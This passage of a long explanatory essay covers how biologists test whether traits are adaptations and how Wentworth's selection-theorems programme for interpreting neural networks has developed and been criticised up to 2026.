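- **O:** selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives open to that population.

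They define adaptationism as the claim that O is true of most traits above the molecular level. The sickle-cell gene shows how I can hold without O. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. On average, only half the children of two parents with one copy each will also have one copy, so selection can't give everyone the best combination.

To test O, researchers build a "censored" model, which includes selection and leaves out other evolutionary forces such as chance. The model's numerical predictions must fit the data, and fit each individual equally well. Suppose a model predicts that animals will dig nests 60% of the time and take over existing nests 40% of the time. A population could match those proportions even if 60% of the animals always dug nests and the rest always took them over. Selection might explain the overall mix, but something else would have to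 explain why the individuals differ.

Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. One was about digger wasps, which choose about a dozen times in their lives whether to dig a nest or enter another wasp's. In New Hampshire the model accurately predicted the mix of digging and entering, and individual wasps didn't differ significantly, which supports O. The model failed in Michigan. The other set compared the sex ratios of 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* with predictions like Hamilton's. Most strains changed their ratios in the predicted direction, but the numbers didn't fit and the strains differed, which supports I but not O.

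Orzack and Sober thought that 40 or 50 such studies might settle the general question within about ten years. But 28 years later, nobody had carried out the test, according to *Empirical adaptationism revisited* (Zhang, 2022).

In *Testing Adaptationism* (2017, first published in 1996), Brandon and Rausher replied that the proposal was badly formulated. It doesn't specify when the history starts. Suppose the fittest of three variants dies out by chance, and selection then spreads the second fittest. Selection is a sufficient explanation only if we start after the loss. A model containing only chance might also fit equally well, so Godfrey-Smith would compare selection models with other models of similar complexity.

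Brandon and Rausher suggested starting when all the relevant variants exist. Zhang replied that the results then can't be added up. A laboratory population of *E. coli* evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen within about fifteen years, while the deep-sea vision of the coelacanth, a fish, may have taken 200 million years, and it isn't clear why each should count as one case. Nor can anyone draw a fair sample of traits, since there is no complete list of them and biologists disagree about what counts as one trait.

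These objections weaken the attempt to measure how far selection explains traits across all of life much more than they weaken the test of a single trait. Most biologists don't need the general measure either. Potochnik argues in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* that they use optimality models to represent the part selection played, and seldom to claim that it was the only important influence.

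### Drift and by-products

Even when selection acts on a trait, it may be too weak to determine the outcome. In a finite population, some variants become more common just because their carriers happen to have more offspring, a process called *genetic drift*. If each copy of a new mutation changes fitness by s in a population of N animals with two copies of each gene, a standard formula gives its chance of eventually taking over:

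(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)).

With no effect on fitness, the chance is 1/(2N). For a population of 10,000, the results are:

| Effect on fitness, s | Chance of taking over | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 400 times |
| 0.00005 | 0.012% | 2.3 times |
| 0.000005 | 0.0055% | 1.1 times |
| −0.00005 | 0.0016% | 0.3 times |
| −0.001 | practically zero | practically zero |

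A mutation's fate therefore depends mostly on luck when its selective advantage is below about 0.00005. Orzack and Sober use the same threshold, calling variants effectively neutral if 2Ns is much less than 1. Even a mutation with a 1% advantage disappears 98 times out of 100, so a population may take a long time to acquire an improvement that a designer would make at once.

Suppose a mutation that slightly shortens a nerve raises an animal's fitness by 0.00001. In a population of 10,000, it would be only about 1.2 times as likely as a neutral mutation to spread to every member, but in a population of 100 million it would be about 4,000 times as likely. Explaining a trait by a small advantage is therefore much more reliable for abundant organisms than for rare ones.

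By-products cause a different problem, because strong selection may act on a trait other than the one being explained. Gould and Lewontin cite experiments in which breeders selected mice only for body size. Brain size also changed, roughly in proportion to body size raised to the power 0.35, so doubling body size would enlarge the brain by about 27%. Someone who saw only the results might wrongly infer that selection had favored intelligence.

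Some by-products later become useful. Many clams and other molluscs have V-shaped patterns on or in their shells. These patterns are often hidden, because the animal lives buried or a thick outer layer covers the shell, so they probably didn't evolve to be seen. They seem to result from the way the shell grows. But in one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, patches in the pattern are translucent, and algae that live inside the clam grow beneath them. An investigator who knew only this species would probably conclude that the pattern evolved to let light reach the algae.

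### Inherited layout and neutral complexity

The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side, it runs from the brain down into the chest, loops under the main artery from the heart and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe this route is several metres long, though the brain and the voice box are much closer together. In the fish ancestors of land animals, the corresponding nerve took a fairly direct route behind a blood vessel that supplied the gills. As necks grew longer and the heart moved down, the vessel pulled the nerve with it.

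The nerve can work without the long route. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the right-hand nerve goes straight to the voice box, but only because a nearby artery has also developed differently. Slightly shortening the loop would not remove it. Evolution would have to rearrange the artery as well, and the present layout may be the best that small changes can reach, as with the local searches that can't solve subset parity. Orzack and Sober could therefore call this layout locally optimal, even though nobody could have predicted the loop from what the nerve does.

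The vertebrate retina is a less clear case. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve cells that process their signals, and the nerve fibres leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. Octopuses have their light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot. The vertebrate layout keeps the receptors next to the tissue that supplies and renews them, and some cells in the retina guide light to the receptors, so the layout may not be the mistake it appears to be. Dennett's warning about underestimating bad designs applies here, but a present benefit doesn't show that selection favoured this layout over the alternative.

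Complexity can also grow without any benefit, through *constructive neutral evolution*. Suppose a gene is copied by accident, so that two identical proteins can each do the same job. If one loses the ability to do part of the job, the loss is harmless because the other still does that part. If the second then loses a different part, the organism needs both. If 20 possible mutations would create this dependence and only one would undo it, then even without selection, the dependence arises about 20 times as readily as it disappears.

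In 2012, Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues showed how this could have happened in a pump that cells use to make some of their compartments acidic. The pump has a ring of six protein units. Most organisms build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi use three and need all of them. The researchers worked out the probable sequence of an ancestral protein from before the third kind existed, made it, and found that it could replace both of its descendants in yeast that lacked them. Each descendant had lost the ability to fit beside certain neighbours in the ring, and a single mutation from its history was enough to reproduce the loss.

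The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since an advantage too slight to detect in a laboratory could still matter in a huge population of yeast. But it undermines the common argument that if removing a part harms an organism, selection must have added the part because it was useful. Georg Hochberg and colleagues found a similar case in hormone receptors in 2020. The receptors join in pairs, and the surfaces where they meet have become so water-repellent that separated receptors are unstable and clump together. Selection has therefore preserved the pairing for hundreds of millions of years, although the researchers found no evidence that it contributes to what the receptors do.

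### Good evidence of adaptation

The best evidence comes from comparing the trait we would expect from how a species lives with the trait we would expect from its evolutionary history. Godfrey-Smith argues that if species A is more closely related to B than to C but lives more like C, and A's trait resembles C's, then selection has probably overridden ancestry. Biologists call this *convergence*. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image, so the lens probably reflects the demands of seeing. Their retinas face opposite ways, which suggests that this difference reflects history.

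Species that inherited a trait from the same ancestor don't count as separate evidence. Suppose a trait evolves in 60% of lineages if selection favours it and in 10% if it doesn't. One origin then supports selection six times as strongly as the alternative. Three independent origins support it 216 times as strongly (6 × 6 × 6), but three species that share one origin still support it only six times as strongly. Real estimates are much less certain than this. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality* describes a similar principle, in which researchers compare how probable a trait would be with and without selection for its supposed role.

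Comparing species can also help biologists choose between two adaptive explanations. In many primates, males are larger than females, perhaps because males fight over mates or because the sexes eat different food. Timothy Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey compared species in 1977 and found more support for the fighting explanation. Variation within a species can also help show whether a trait has a function. In clams, V-shaped patterns usually vary a great deal between individuals, but they vary much less in species where they seem to have a function.

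A close numerical fit is strong evidence if the prediction came before the data and the rival explanations predict something else, as with Barlow's formula for the size of insect lenses. It is weaker if the modeller chose what to maximise after seeing the data. Modellers can't make that choice from theory alone. Metz (2008) proves that evolution simply maximises a population's growth rate, or the number of offspring per lifetime, only when organisms and their environment affect each other in particularly simple ways. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* concludes that it may be a mistake to look for a quantity that selection always maximises. It recommends finding principles that hold under stated conditions and showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. For Hamilton's wasps, that means checking where the males mate and whether a mother can tell how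 many other females have laid eggs there.

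## Using selection theorems to read trained networks

Researchers can't rerun the evolution of a wasp, but they can often repeat a neural network's training, look through its training data and record every number the network computes. *Mechanistic interpretability* uses this access to explain how a network turns inputs into outputs, usually by finding circuits with recognisable functions.

Wentworth complained that this knowledge doesn't accumulate. Physicists can reuse the laws of mechanics in millions of settings, but most findings about one network lose their value when the next one comes out, especially if it has a new architecture or handles a new kind of data. Companies therefore have little reason to pay for them. Researchers in the field describe a similar problem. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), most work has covered just three families of model,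 and it is an open question whether the conclusions apply to others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of which findings should carry over.

Wentworth's proposed solution was to use selection theorems in both directions:

1. Find an interpretable structure in a trained network, such as a circuit that acts as a filter.
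2. Reason *backward* through a theorem to whatever selected for that structure. In Wentworth's example, the filter turns out to correspond to a natural abstraction in the training data.
3. Reason *forward* to the circuit that the same abstraction should have produced in another network trained on similar data, perhaps with a different architecture.

If the structure doesn't recur, it was an accident of one network, and Wentworth thought it probably wouldn't have been useful for later networks anyway.

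Wentworth objected to searching two networks for matching parts because this kind of matching problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Training a third network to do the matching would mean trusting one opaque system to explain another. And someone who only compares networks can't tell in advance which change of architecture will break the method. The last objection seems the strongest, since a problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable for real networks.

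Wentworth acknowledged that the method needs theorems that nobody had proved. The first would probably be about simple natural abstractions, with theorems about internal optimisation or self-models coming much later. But experiments could guide the work, since researchers can change the training data and see whether a structure disappears.

### What each step requires

A selection theorem implies that if the data have feature A, the network will have structure P. We can infer A from P only if nothing else produces P. Suppose a fifth of all datasets have feature A and always produce P, but a quarter of the others produce it too. A network with P then has only an even chance of having been trained on data with A. In simulations, changing goals and connection costs each produced modular networks, so we can't tell from the modules alone which was responsible.

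Some of the similarity between trained networks probably comes from their architecture, so the cause may not be in the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and finds that the internal activity of untrained networks, whose parameters are still random, is *more* alike than that of trained ones. Researchers who have the training data can at least check whether it has feature A, and for a small network they can remove A and train again.

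A different problem with the forward step is that a theorem may guarantee a structure without indicating where it is or what form it takes. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) trained networks on operations from seven mathematical groups, including clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. All the networks used the same general algorithm, but networks from different training runs learned different features for carrying it out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues that several apparently conflicting accounts of how networks do clock arithmetic describe versions of one algorithm. Someone who understood one of these networks would know what sort of algorithm to expect in the next, but would still have to find out which version it used.

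### Predicting the shape of a network's beliefs

The nearest thing to a working forward step comes from research on prediction. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. An observer who starts listening at a random moment doesn't know the source's position in the cycle. The observer's *belief state* is a list η of the probabilities of the three positions. After a digit x, Bayesian updating changes it to

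η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from each position to each other one.

If the first two digits are 01, the coin toss must come next. If they are 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance that the next digit is 0 is therefore 50% in both cases. But if it is 0, the digit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An observer who remembered only "50%" could not predict that later digit. As in the Gooder Regulator theorem, the memory has to distinguish pasts that imply different futures.

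In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that transformers trained only to predict the next token would represent whole belief states. An earlier theorem implies this for ideal recurrent networks, which carry a single state from step to step, but it was only a hypothesis for transformers, which can access all the earlier tokens.

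Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points form a fractal, which the researchers could calculate from the source alone. They searched the 64-dimensional activity of the transformer's last layer for the plane that best matched the belief states. The activity on that plane reproduced the fractal, even for inputs they hadn't used to find the plane. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared.

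The second source emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next token. No single layer represented these belief states well, but all the layers combined did, so searching only the last layer would have missed their structure. Distances between the network's representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), and followed differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

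Infinitely many sources can produce the same stream of tokens, so reasoning backward from the geometry can identify at most the simplest one. The task alone also doesn't force the form that training produced, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that someone built by hand to solve the second task perfectly *without* representing the belief states in this linear way.

To predict where the structure will be, one must also consider the architecture. Bayesian updating takes one token at a time, while a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from many tokens in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out what attention could do instead for Mess3. It can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if that token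 were the only one. Each step further back multiplies a token's influence by 1 − 3x, where x measures how readily the hidden state changes. When x is 0.15, the influence falls by 45% with each step. Partway through a one-layer transformer, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal that closely matched this calculation, and the next stage of processing turned it into the correct belief states.

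The prediction also holds across architectures, as Wentworth's third step requires. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the predicted geometry in transformers and two kinds of recurrent network. For some sources, the networks used far fewer dimensions than a list of probabilities for ordinary hidden states would need, so a researcher looking only for such a list would have been looking for the wrong structure. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers sources that respond to each other. If the sources start out uncorrelated, a network can store its beliefs about each one separately without losing information, and trained transformers did so. In this respect, the transformers resemble the robot with two switches more than the one with the four-position dial.

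### Having the information and using it

Querying an agent's behaviour, as Richens and colleagues did, can't rule out that the agent relies on a stored list of answers. Shai and colleagues decoded belief states from a network's internal activity, so the information is present there. But the network may not use it, or may represent something else from which the belief states can be calculated. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, a claim that a circuit computes something is a claim about cause and effect.

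Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tried both decoding and intervention on six ordinary language models. Without training the models further, they gave them long strings of letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. After about 15,000 letters, a linear function of the models' activity recovered the belief states, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 in the best layers. They then replaced the belief state at the last ten positions with a different one. In the later layers, this mostly shifted the models' predictions to those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect.

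This is good evidence that something in the edited activity affects the next prediction, but it may not be the full belief state. A belief state determines the probabilities of the next token, so changing one also changes the other. Balcells and colleagues altered the remaining information and detected the change in later layers, but they didn't establish that this information affects predictions further ahead. The models also didn't fully use the information they had. One typically predicted only about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, although in most cases its activity contained enough information to do better.

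In all these experiments, the researchers knew the source. With ordinary text, they would have to infer it from the structure. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of the 13 most promising groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled control groups passed this test. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson steered the model towards particular corners, scoring 0.42 against 0.36 for the best control.

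The corners of that group seemed to correspond to writing in the first, second and third person, but another language model judging the results couldn't reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. So the backward step produced a plausible guess about one variable. The search may also have to cover more complicated shapes, since *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that a language model's beliefs about an unknown average and spread lie on curved surfaces.

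### Plans in a game-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play from rewards, without a built-in world model. Each position in the network's layers corresponds to a square on the board, which gave them a clue about where to look.

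They guessed that a planning network would represent, for every square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Linear classifiers could predict both from the network's activity. Classifiers given only the board did far worse, so the successful ones were probably not computing the plans themselves.

The decoded plans often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. Sometimes the network started with an obvious route and replaced it when it turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting, its plans improved as it continued to compute.

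To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. They changed the network's activity to discourage the short route and suggest the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random changes of similar size.

| Successful interventions | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
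|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, decoded plan | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Player's route, random change | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, decoded plan | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random change | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The results for random changes varied widely, so the comparison for boxes in the first layer is weak, but the effect in the third layer is hard to explain unless the network acts on its plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) continues the analysis by tracing how particular filters in this type of network extend a plan from square to square.

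These experiments changed how the network reached its goal but not the goal itself, which was still to put every box on a target. They also don't confirm the agent-like structure that Wentworth hoped to prove. Bush and colleagues deliberately used a definition of planning that doesn't require a separate world model. They found evidence of planning in one other game and one other type of network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan. They also chose which two facts to look for using their understanding of Sokoban, not a theorem.

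### When two agents must have the same memory

It would be easier to carry a finding from one network to another if all competent networks had to have the same internal states. Nayebi proves a result of this kind about memory. Choose a set of tests and a margin γ. For each history, record whether the agent should bet confidently on "yes" (a probability of at least ½ + γ), bet confidently on "no" (at most ½ − γ), or do neither, for every test. This list is the history's *decision profile*. The corollary assumes that:

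- both agents' average regret approaches zero on the same tests and pairs of histories
- both memories are *minimal*, meaning that two histories with the same profile always leave the same memory
- whenever two histories have different profiles, at least one test calls for opposite confident bets on them.

Each agent's memory M is then a function of the other's on the histories that the tests cover:

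M₁ = φ(M₂) and M₂ = ψ(M₁).

Low regret forces both memories to separate histories with different profiles, and minimality prevents them from making any other distinctions. Both agents therefore divide the histories into the same groups.

Half of this conclusion depends on minimality, which is as hard to guarantee here as in the Gooder Regulator theorem and can conflict with what training rewards. If γ is 0.4, minimality requires two histories that give a robot a 92% and a 96% chance of finding its charger to leave the same memory, unless another test separates them. But a network trained to predict exact probabilities is rewarded for distinguishing them. The third condition is also demanding, because chances of 90% and 60% give different profiles but don't call for opposite bets, so some other test must call for them.

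Even when all the conditions hold, the memories match only up to relabelling, so the robot with the dial and the robot with the switches would count as having converged. Someone who had found the "wet floor" switch in one would still have to find where the other stores that fact.

### Similarity between real networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something broader, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The pressures it suggests resemble an informal selection theorem. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best one. Nayebi presents the corollary as complementary to this hypothesis, but neither implies the other. The corollary requires agents to be competent on the same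 tests, while the hypothesis also covers networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text. The hypothesis also concerns which things a network represents as close together (its geometry), and relabelling can change that completely.

Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to the language model, then counted how many matched. Better language models agreed more with vision models.

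The agreement depends heavily on the size of the collection. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured an overlap of 13.5% with 1,024 pairs but only 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, the nearest match for a photograph of a car may be almost any other vehicle. In a large one, the vision model can pick a car seen from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable, so Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but not fine detail.

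Researchers also disagree about whether larger networks are more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity scores rise with size even for unrelated networks, because larger networks have more dimensions and their extra layers give researchers more chances to find a good match. They shuffled the pairs to see what scores chance would produce. After they corrected for chance, most of the trend towards overall similarity disappeared. Networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore distinguishes similarity in the relations between items from similarity in distances.

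Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can hide a real trend when researchers report only the best match among all pairs of layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the correction did not change the trend's direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

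Shi and colleagues also prove that in a simple linear network, the data and the task alone don't determine the geometry, because the training procedure determines whether distances match across separate runs. Their experiments on networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, so it is unclear how far the result extends. A theorem that predicts where one network's concepts will lie in another may need to account for how both were trained.

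## How the programme has been judged, 2021 to 2026

Most of the theorems that Wentworth's founding post called for did not exist, so its first readers could judge the programme only by its promise. Rohin Shah, who commented at length in 2021, had argued that coherence doesn't imply goals, so some people expected him to be hostile. He explained that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as a money-like resource that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, and that he had no objection to theorems that supplied one. He thought such theorems could plausibly reveal something about how AI systems will behave, though he didn't expect one to prove that any intelligent agent would cause a catastrophe. He was more excited about studying particular routes to advanced AI, but rated the programme above other alignment research he had seen proposed.

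The exchange also showed how easy it is to overstate the existing results. In his draft summary, Shah suggested that machine-learning training would select agents that don't waste resources, and that these agents would therefore look like expected utility maximisers. Wentworth pointed out that the coherence theorems assume agents have no internal state, though trained agents often do, and Shah added that condition. Wentworth also didn't want to infer human values from behaviour alone, and he expected theorems about embedding to let researchers use the brain's internal structure as well.

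LessWrong users review each year's posts about a year later, and two reviewed the selection theorems post favourably. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, called the programme one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment. She said it applied directly to systems built with machine learning and gave contributors detailed advice. The direct application had not yet been demonstrated, as the AI Safety Camp team had just failed to evolve modular networks under alternating goals.

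DragonGod would have replaced "agent" with a wider category, but still considered selection theorems the most promising approach to the theory of agents. Part of the argument was that it is often easier to prove what happens in the limit of strong optimisation than at any particular stage, and that a property that emerges in the limit should become more reliable as systems improve. DragonGod admitted that this felt almost too good to be true.

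I think the comparison with computer science, which inspired the argument, also shows its weakness.

A property that selection guarantees in the limit may be missing from every system that anyone builds. Similarly, a sorting method that takes 1,000·n·log₂ n steps is faster in the limit than one that takes n² steps, but it is slower for lists of up to about 13,700 items.

Thomas Kwa, who had offered the prize for a theorem about agent-like structure, was more reserved about a year later. He valued the post for the lesson that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection. But he had seen little research on selection theorems in the couple of years since, and wondered if the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. This seems fair for the time, since most of the recent theorems about world models came later.

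### Soares on the mathematics of abstraction

Nate Soares was harsher in 2023 about Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, a problem Soares had worked on himself and hoped to see solved. After questioning Wentworth at length, he concluded that the technical ideas were oversold.

Soares criticised a theorem about the information that survives when one repeatedly resamples the parts of a system. He found that it worked only for infinitely many variables, and he constructed a case in which the answer for infinitely many variables differed from the limit of the answers for finitely many. The theorem therefore implied nothing about a concept such as "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows.

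His other main complaint concerned a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result about when a few numbers can summarise any amount of data. If people's heights follow a bell curve, for example, the average and spread of a sample contain all the sample's information about that curve. Wentworth had reasoned that if only a little information connects distant parts of the world, a short summary of local observations should capture it. Soares replied that the theorem *assumes* a short summary exists, which was what he wanted explained.

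The two do not always go together, as the Cauchy distribution shows. It looks like a bell curve with very fat tails. Even if only its centre is unknown, no short list of numbers keeps all the information a large sample contains about that centre. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap in the theorems and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

Soares wondered whether Wentworth had meant the mathematics only as suggestive, but Wentworth read a draft and said he had not. Soares asked him to be more careful about implying that theorems supported his informal claims. Soares was still enthusiastic about the research on balance, because he thought good intuitions were harder to acquire than caution.

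Natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell introduced in late 2023, resolve the complaint about infinity because their error bounds apply to finite systems, such as 2,000 coin flips. They don't fully resolve the complaint about summaries, since the theorem assumes that a natural latent exists, and many systems don't have one.

### From selection theorems to natural latents

Wentworth's yearly posts show that his own priorities also changed. In 2021, *The Plan* put abstraction first and selection theorems next, and Wentworth expected to "ride that train most of the way to the destination". He thought advanced AI was probably 10 to 15 years away and gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. There were informal arguments that broad and robust optima lead to modularity, compression, good generalisation and goal-directedness, and the task was to turn these into proofs, starting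 with modularity.

By May 2022, AXRP was introducing his research as a plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, with selection theorems as one topic among several. That year he also stopped treating human values as the main target for an early advanced AI and wanted to find out which targets an AI's internal concepts could express, such as human values or a willingness to accept correction. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, he wrote that this had a small effect on his research, making him care "marginally less about convergent type signatures of values" and marginally more about the architectures that pursue them. But he had ranked understanding human values first among the uses of selection theorems, so the change removed some of the original motivation.

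At the end of 2023, *The Plan − 2023 Version* divided the work into finding the natural abstractions in an environment and finding the natural units inside a trained or evolved system. Wentworth wrote that he had previously thought of the second part as selection theorems, and now guessed that singular learning theory had the right picture of it. He hoped to connect the two parts with a "grand theorem" proving that certain structures in a system under selection tend to match natural abstractions in its surroundings. Researchers could then train a network on an environment and examine those structures to learn which parts of the environment should be treated as distinct things.

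The same post reports a test on *E. coli*, one of the systems that had prompted the question. Some years earlier, Wentworth had taken equations that biologists developed to describe how the bacterium follows chemicals, and searched them for a simple kind of probabilistic model. The search required only linear equations, so it was feasible, but its results were extremely unstable because far too many different models fitted. Wentworth concluded that people rely on further constraints when they recognise an agent. One, he suggested, is that the variables in the agent's model must correspond to things in its environment. This is evidence against the simplest approach, which is to look for any part of a system that can be described as a model.

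In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply natural latents. They spent three to four months on an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for instance to move one person's head. It didn't work well, and they came to regard the project as a major mistake because they learned little from it. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable. Wentworth's estimate of the chance of a good outcome fell below 50%, mainly because he had given up hope that the wider field would soon agree on its basic questions and methods.

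In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents a major foothold but says that the main focus has moved on. One of the two remaining problems is how patterns in data get "burned in" to a trained system. Ideally, researchers would find laws for how a network represents structure before knowing what that structure is, then use the network to learn about the world. This problem is close to the question that selection theorems were meant to answer, but after four years it was the part of the plan with the least progress, and Wentworth describes it as much less well understood than the problem of finding abstractions in physical systems.

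### Interfaces under selection pressure

Wentworth cites *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* as an example of what progress might look like, but warns that it is not a solid result and probably not the right approach. It comes closest to the original aim because it tries to predict a feature of a system's internal structure from how training searches for solutions.

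The example is a pair of electronic components in series. Training adjusts both so that the whole circuit turns a voltage near logical 0 into another near logical 0, and likewise for logical 1. An *interface* specifies which voltages may represent each value at some point in the circuit. There is one at the input (A₀), one between the components (A₁) and one at the output (A₂). At the input, anything up to 1.2 volts might count as 0 and anything from 3.5 to 5 volts as 1. The code between the components can be strange. Very high and very low voltages could both mean 0, and middling ones 1, as long as the second component decodes them correctly.

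Once the interfaces are fixed, each component can use any internal settings that respect the interfaces on either side of it. The number of working combinations is therefore the product of the numbers for each component, and its logarithm is a sum:

H(A₀, A₁, A₂) = H₁(A₀, A₁) + H₂(A₁, A₂).

The prediction is that training will lead to interfaces with H close to its maximum, because a search is more likely to find solutions that many settings can produce.

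Suppose the input and output interfaces are fixed, and only the range of voltages allowed in the middle can vary. A wider range makes the first component's job easier, since more outputs are acceptable, but the second component then has to handle more inputs. With invented numbers:

| Range allowed in the middle | Settings for component 1 | Settings for component 2 | Working combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
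| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Medium | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Wide | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |

The first component alone would favour the wide range, and the second alone would favour the narrow one, but the medium range allows the most combinations. The count doesn't always pick out a single interface, because a precise first component and a tolerant second one would satisfy all three.

This claim is more specific than the general one that training finds broad optima, since it predicts what passes between the parts. But it assumes the system already has two parts, so it can't explain why modules arise. It also assumes that the search finds solutions in proportion to how many settings produce them, but a local search may be unable to reach the solutions that the most settings produce.

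One commenter objected that real tasks leave few settings free. Unless a task is very easy for a network of that size, training will use any spare capacity to reduce the loss a little more, if only by memorising extra examples. Some freedom always remains, because rearranging the 500 hidden units of a simple network gives 500! equivalent settings, a number with more than a thousand digits. But this is true whatever the network has learned, so it gives no information about what the network has learned.

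The commenter suggested checking, one input at a time, which parameters can vary without affecting the network's output. For example, a circuit that stores the location of the Eiffel Tower can vary freely on most inputs, because most inputs don't require that fact. Seeing which parameters are free on which inputs might reveal a network's separate skills and memories. This seems a promising repair, but it would replace the original argument's single count with a separate count for each input.

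### Objections to the 2025 plan

A commenter on the 2025 update objected more broadly that Wentworth jumps straight from a few examples to a general theory of abstraction. The commenter compared this to the mistake Francis Bacon criticised in Aristotle's followers, and recommended studying particular words in detail and generalising slowly. The commenter's example was that natural latents seemed to lump together individual objects, such as one particular tree, and general categories, such as "tree", while linguists distinguish the two from the start.

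Another commenter agreed, and doubted that there is a formula for good concepts any more than for a strong economy. The commenter guessed that 10,000 people had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to our understanding of concepts. The first critic strongly disagreed with that comparison, and ranked Wentworth third among philosophers of alignment.

The update contains a partial answer. It describes using natural latents to identify the components of a physical system, such as the wires and transistors in a circuit, and also clusters of similar things, so the theory does treat the two cases differently. It lists things that natural latents leave unexplained, including how a mind represents information and which laws connect its high-level variables. It also proposes to check the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, but the attempts on images and fluids were checks of this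 kind, and neither gave the theory much support. The critic's advice to work through more cases before generalising therefore seems sound, even if the theory turns out to be right about the cases it covers.

The commenters also disagreed about whether goals are a separate part of a mind. Wentworth's plan is to find a good target among an AI's concepts and write it into the AI's search process, which requires that process to have a separate place for a goal. A sceptic argued that a person's values are spread across habits, principles and relationships, so no small edit could make someone devote 50 years to an arbitrary mathematical problem. One reply was that people can imagine having different goals and plan for them almost as well as for their own, so their planning ability must be largely independent of their goals.

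The sceptic accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for decades of it. Solving a hard problem means repeatedly asking which questions are worth pursuing, and anyone who does that will eventually ask why they are working on the problem at all. If this is right, an agent could have a search process that accepts many short-term goals, as Wentworth's conjecture about agent-like structure requires, without having a single place that holds its long-term goals.

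### Who took it up

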